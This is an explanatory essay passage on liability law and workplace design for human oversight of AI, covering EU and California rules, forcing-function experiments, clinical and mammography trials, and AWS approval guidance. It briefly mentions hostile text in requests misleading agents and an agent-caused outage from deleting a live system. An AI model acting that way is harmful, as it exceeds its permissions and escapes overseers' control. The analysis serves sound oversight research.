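The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, gives victims a claim that the AI Act does not. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the maker pay for harm from a defect even if the maker was careful. The maker can't reduce what it owes a victim even if someone else, such as the operator, contributed to the harm. If a European court found a car defective in a case like *Benavides*, the carmaker would owe the victims all of their compensation instead of 33% of it, and could then try to recover some from the driver.

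Proving a defect in a complex system is difficult, especially when the maker has the evidence. Electrek reports that in October 2025, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. Under the Directive, courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence. Htin also highlights a presumption that helps victims when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to show how an AI system caused the harm. Victims still have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the maker can rebut the presumption with evidence.

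The Directive would do little for the woman whose payments stopped, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It is also aimed mainly at makers and sellers. Omitting letters from a summary could be a product defect, but the target of 400 drafts a day is a management decision. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so a claim over the target would depend on each country's own law.

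Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan describes the law in a piece for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. It stops companies from repeating Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, though that argument failed even without such a law.

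AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI system, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault. The insurer, for example, could still say that the officer should have caught the error. The law doesn't make companies examine how they arranged the work between the operator and the system, and it may even give them more reason to blame the operator.

The rules give the three parties different incentives:

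| Rule | Operator | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fault, as in *Benavides* | Take care, because carelessness costs money | Test workloads, if the operator is an employee | Prevent foreseeable misuse, although the operator's share reduces the bill |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Respond when the car demands it | Oversee vehicles that travel with no user-in-charge | Make the car safe without anyone watching |
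| EU AI Act | Few direct duties | Appoint and train overseers, perhaps only on paper | Build controls and explain the system's limits |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Avoid a claim from a maker that has paid the victim | Little change, unless it substantially modifies the product | Find defects and keep evidence |
| California's AB 316 | Keep a record of the care taken | Prepare another defence, which may be the operator's mistake | Prepare another defence, which may be the deployer's mistake |

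None of the four statutes directly limits how many drafts an insurer can give one officer. Ordinary negligence law can apply to that decision, but only after someone has suffered a loss, found out why, and sued.

### Agents from several suppliers

Finding out why a decision went wrong is harder when an AI system chooses other AI systems to do part of the work. Suppose the insurer replaces its drafting system with a coordinating agent from one company. For each file, the coordinator picks a document reader from a second company and a summary writer from a third, with no person choosing the combination. The reader skips the scanned letter, the writer summarises the file without it, and the coordinator drafts a refusal.

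Srinivasan argues that three familiar legal approaches are hard to apply to systems of interacting AI agents. Product liability assumes that a manufacturer chose the components in advance. An employer's liability for those acting on its behalf assumes that somebody authorised what they did. Courts could hold the companies jointly liable but would need to know what each one contributed, and most of these systems don't record what the agents passed to one another.

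The last problem is probably the most serious. AB 316 would seem to bar all three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but each could still blame the other two. Suppose the woman's losses are $9,000 and she can prove only that the document reader's developer was 20% at fault. If each company is liable only for its own share, she gets $1,800. If the companies are jointly liable, that developer pays her the full $9,000 and has to pursue the others for their shares.

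Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent, and that legislators decide how to divide liability. One of her options is to presume that the coordinator's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer shows otherwise. Logs would settle cases in which one agent plainly failed, but they would help less if every agent worked as its maker intended and the harm came from how they worked together, as with the insurer's scanner, summaries and fraud filter.

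Under her presumption, the woman would know which developer to sue, and that company could use its contracts to make the others share the cost. But the coordinator's developer may know nothing about disability claims, while the insurer knows that refusals often depend on a specialist's letter and can test the whole chain on old files before using it. A presumption against the insurer would put the cost on the company best placed to run that test.

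## Does redesigning the work reduce the failures?

Even if a court makes an insurer pay for a missed letter, the insurer still has to work out how to stop missing letters. Trying changes to the work also tests the system approach. If the same officers catch more errors under a new arrangement, the old arrangement was one cause of the misses, and somebody could have removed it. For example, B-17 pilots confused the landing gear and flap controls less often after Alphonse Chapanis put a rubber wheel on the landing gear control.

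Whether a redesign reduces failures doesn't settle whether the officers were at fault. Failures may continue because the redesign was a bad idea, and they may fall even if the officers were negligent, just as a crash barrier also saves drivers who were looking at their phones.

### Deciding before the AI does

People who see an AI system's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. To limit this, an organisation can hide the AI's answer until the person has recorded their own. The record also lets an investigator see whether the AI changed the person's mind.

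*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, they were asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI system suggested a swap and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. Designs like these, which push people to think before they accept an answer, are called cognitive forcing functions.

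When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion straight away picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

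Across all the questions, though, accuracy was almost the same with the two approaches, at 56% and 57%. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, forcing must have lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Participants seem to have resisted some good advice along with the bad. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking a button, so the benefit may come from slowing people down.

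The order made little difference to doctors either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI system's opinion on difficult cases before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher. But the system was at least as good as the doctors, so accepting its advice mostly helped their scores. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order protects people from bad advice.

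The trial also revealed an unexpected problem in the second group, where doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently first, its opinions seemed to lean towards the doctor's. An organisation that wants two separate opinions has to record both before either side sees the other's.

*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes another experiment, in which radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often and found it less helpful. Less agreement is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. Deciding first also takes time. At 12 minutes a file, a claims officer who decided every claim this way would be back to 40 claims a day. If the insurer required this only for refusals, and 100 of a day's 400 drafts were refusals, they would take 20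 hours, or two and a half officers' working day.

### Letting the AI check the person

The insurer could also reverse the roles, so that the AI checks the person's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that does this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The clinician examines the patient and fills in the record, while a language model checks it in the background. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that is optional to read, and a red pop-up interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it.

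The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the alerts.

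Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The physicians also rated written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that a later randomised trial again found better decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. The errors could still have been harmful. In the first study, only about 4% of patients said they weren't feeling better at follow-up, which left little room for improvement.

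This is good evidence that an arrangement can reduce people's errors. The arrangement is less useful for catching the AI's errors, because the clinician does the original work. An insurer that copied Penda would have officers decide claims themselves and have the software flag a letter they had missed. That would probably have helped the woman, but the insurer would give up most of the speed it had paid for.

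### Asking a question at the right moment

It takes less effort to leave the AI's answer in view and interrupt the person with a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

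The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts least often and the what-if group most often, but neither differed significantly from people given no prompt. Doing both exercises didn't help, although participants rated that combination the most helpful.

The paper's adjusted analysis is harder to interpret. In it, the assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate answer than people with no prompt. The tasks with planted errors also look easier than the others, which is the reverse of the raw results. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accuracy backwards in that model. If they did, the assumptions question made people more accurate; otherwise, it made them less accurate.

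Other results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence. This was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, which fits the meal experiment, where the benefit appeared mainly among those who enjoy it. Liu and Wu's more successful prompts appeared only when the doctor and the AI disagreed, so timing may matter more than wording.

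*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This is probably the most useful finding for the insurer. Putting page 31 beside the refusal lets the officer check it in seconds, whereas with a prompt like "Have you considered all the evidence?" the officer still has to spend five minutes opening attachments.

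### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes adds a fake image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An insurer could plant wrong drafts in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues call such items "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Planting errors could help officers by making errors less rare. Adding eight drafts with planted errors to 400 genuine ones would raise the error rate from 1% to about 3%, and people tend to keep looking when they find things more often. Officers would also get the feedback they now lack.

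The insurer would learn even more than the officers. Suppose it plants 40 errors a week in each officer's queue. An officer who can properly check only one draft in five, and catches 90% of the errors in those, will find about seven of the 40. If everyone finds about seven, the target is the problem, and the insurer has run the substitution test without waiting for anyone to be harmed. An officer who finds only one would stand out, but among 20 equally careful officers, chance alone would produce at least one score that low in about 7% of weeks. The manager should therefore look at several weeks of results before judging anyone.

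The planted drafts have to resemble the real errors. If the insurer plants refusals with the wrong claimant's name, officers will learn to check names and still miss letters. The software also has to withdraw every planted refusal before it reaches a claimant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. They propose the monitoring without testing whether it reduces errors.

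### Fewer files and more varied work

The most direct remedy for a target of 400 is to lower it. An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to help. The pathology experts who took part gave the AI system's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and seemed to rely on it more when they faced a countdown.

In the earlier example, five officers sharing the queue caught about 3.6 of the day's four errors, while one officer checking at random caught 0.72. The four extra officers cost $1,920 a day, including office costs, or roughly $670 for each additional error caught. A wrongful refusal costs the claimant $2,000, so society gains from the lower target. The insurer may not, because it pays the salaries and doesn't bear the claimant's loss.

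Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between tasks, including between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same work. A claims officer might spend one day a week deciding 40 files from scratch. This would address Bainbridge's worry about lost skills, and recruits would learn how often a genuine file contains a specialist's letter. It would also leave 400 drafts for someone else to review that day. The proposal is based on research into fatigue and lost skill, and is much less well tested than the forcing designs.

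### Two readers for the riskiest mammograms

Managers with a fixed number of staff can instead decide which cases should get the most attention. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden is a large randomised test of this idea. In the group given standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

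Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers assigned to the two groups at random. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
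|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers (missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years), per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that about one examination in eight got a second reader. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

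AI-supported screening improved sensitivity, but the gain is easy to overstate. With about 53,000 women in each group, it found roughly 75 more cancers, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 64 or so would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI support. Finding them may have led to earlier treatment, or to treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

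MASAI is strong evidence that how a clinic divides the work affects what it misses. Both groups of women were in the same screening programme, so more careful radiologists are unlikely to explain the result. But the AI system both chose who got a second reader and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

The trial also kept a radiologist on every mammogram, which is safer than having radiologists read only the uncertain ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers aren't visible at screening, so no reader could find them. But if a clinic relied on the score alone,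 no radiologist would see the visible cancers that the system rated as low risk.

The claims office has the same problem. A draft may look certain even when it is based on a summary that omits the letter. The insurer would do better to route files by a fact that the drafting system doesn't control, such as whether a refused claim contains a scanned attachment that the software couldn't read.

### Making each approval matter less

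Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives similar advice to companies that use AI agents. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules, rather than a language model, to determine which actions need approval, because hostile text in a request could mislead a model. Agents can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval. If nobody responds in time, the system normally blocks the action.

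Suppose an agent makes 300 requests in a session and one of them is dangerous. If the rules let 290 harmless requests through, the reviewer sees only ten and can spend 30 times as long on each. The reviewer is also less likely to stop looking, because one request in ten is dangerous instead of one in 300. But if the rules class a dangerous request as harmless, nobody will see it.

Developers can go further and remove an agent's power to do harm. If an agent can't delete a live system, nobody has to catch the deletion in time. If Amazon's account of the cause is right, narrower permissions would probably have prevented the Kiro outage, whoever was using the tool. The insurer could let its system start payments but not stop them, so that an officer would have to write every refusal. The insurer would then pay some claims it should have refused. Staff who find such limits inconvenient will also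 ask for exceptions. AWS warns against approving a whole class of future actions at once, because that removes human oversight from all of them.

### Does repeated approval break down?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks companies rely too heavily on approval. In an interview quoted in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), he said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room staff who stop responding to alarms after enough false ones. Anthropic's experiment supports him, since testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session.

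Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated guardrails limit what it does, and logs record whom it acted for. Brandwine says he is responsible if his agent writes a script that causes an outage. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and that human review slows them down, which gives the company an interest in this view.

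The proposal is fair only if the responsible person controls what the agent can do. Someone who is held responsible for an agent without knowing what it can do, or without seeing its actions in time to stop them, is in a moral crumple zone.

Amazon still uses human approval for some of its own work. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after outages, the company added senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* argues for keeping people involved in decisions about public benefits, where a mistake can leave a family without support.

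Mammography is a good counterexample to the strongest version of Brandwine's claim. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. In MASAI, they still found most of the cancers. But radiologists are specialists who examine the image itself, while someone approving an agent's command often sees only the command's name.

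The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both positions are compatible with having a person approve a few consequential actions, with enough time and information to refuse. Brandwine objects to constant approvals, and AWS also warns that reviewing every action produces "rubber-stamp approvals" while reviewing none produces "unbounded autonomy".

### Redesigns in daily use

Experiments with forcing designs are short. The meal study took about 15 minutes, and the sessions that Everett and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues ran took about an hour. A question that makes someone think the first time they see it may no longer do so by the 200th.

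When Penda set the threshold for alerts too low in its clinics, clinicians were at risk of ignoring them, so it stopped showing red alerts for many gaps in a patient's history. Clinicians were also reluctant to take back a plan they had already explained to the patient, so the timing of the advice mattered.

People also dislike being slowed down. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer that removes whatever users complain about could therefore remove the features that protect them from the system's errors.

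Safeguards can also interfere with one another. In Penda's early tests, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check, which could produce another alert while the clinician was still typing. Engineers found the loop and removed it before clinicians got used to dismissing alerts. STPA is meant to find such interactions by analyzing the system's design.

A redesign is likely to fail if it is adopted without the staff, time and authority it needs. Quinn objects that Amazon's mandatory peer reviews depend on engineers, whom the company has been laying off by the thousands. Naming a safety lead, which helped teams of AI agents, would do little for an insurer if the lead had no time to test anything and no power to lower the target. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, a fit state of mind, and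 the motivation to do the job properly. A new rule alone provides none of these. If the insurer requires a six-minute check of each of the 100 daily refusals but hires nobody, it adds ten hours of work to an eight-hour day.
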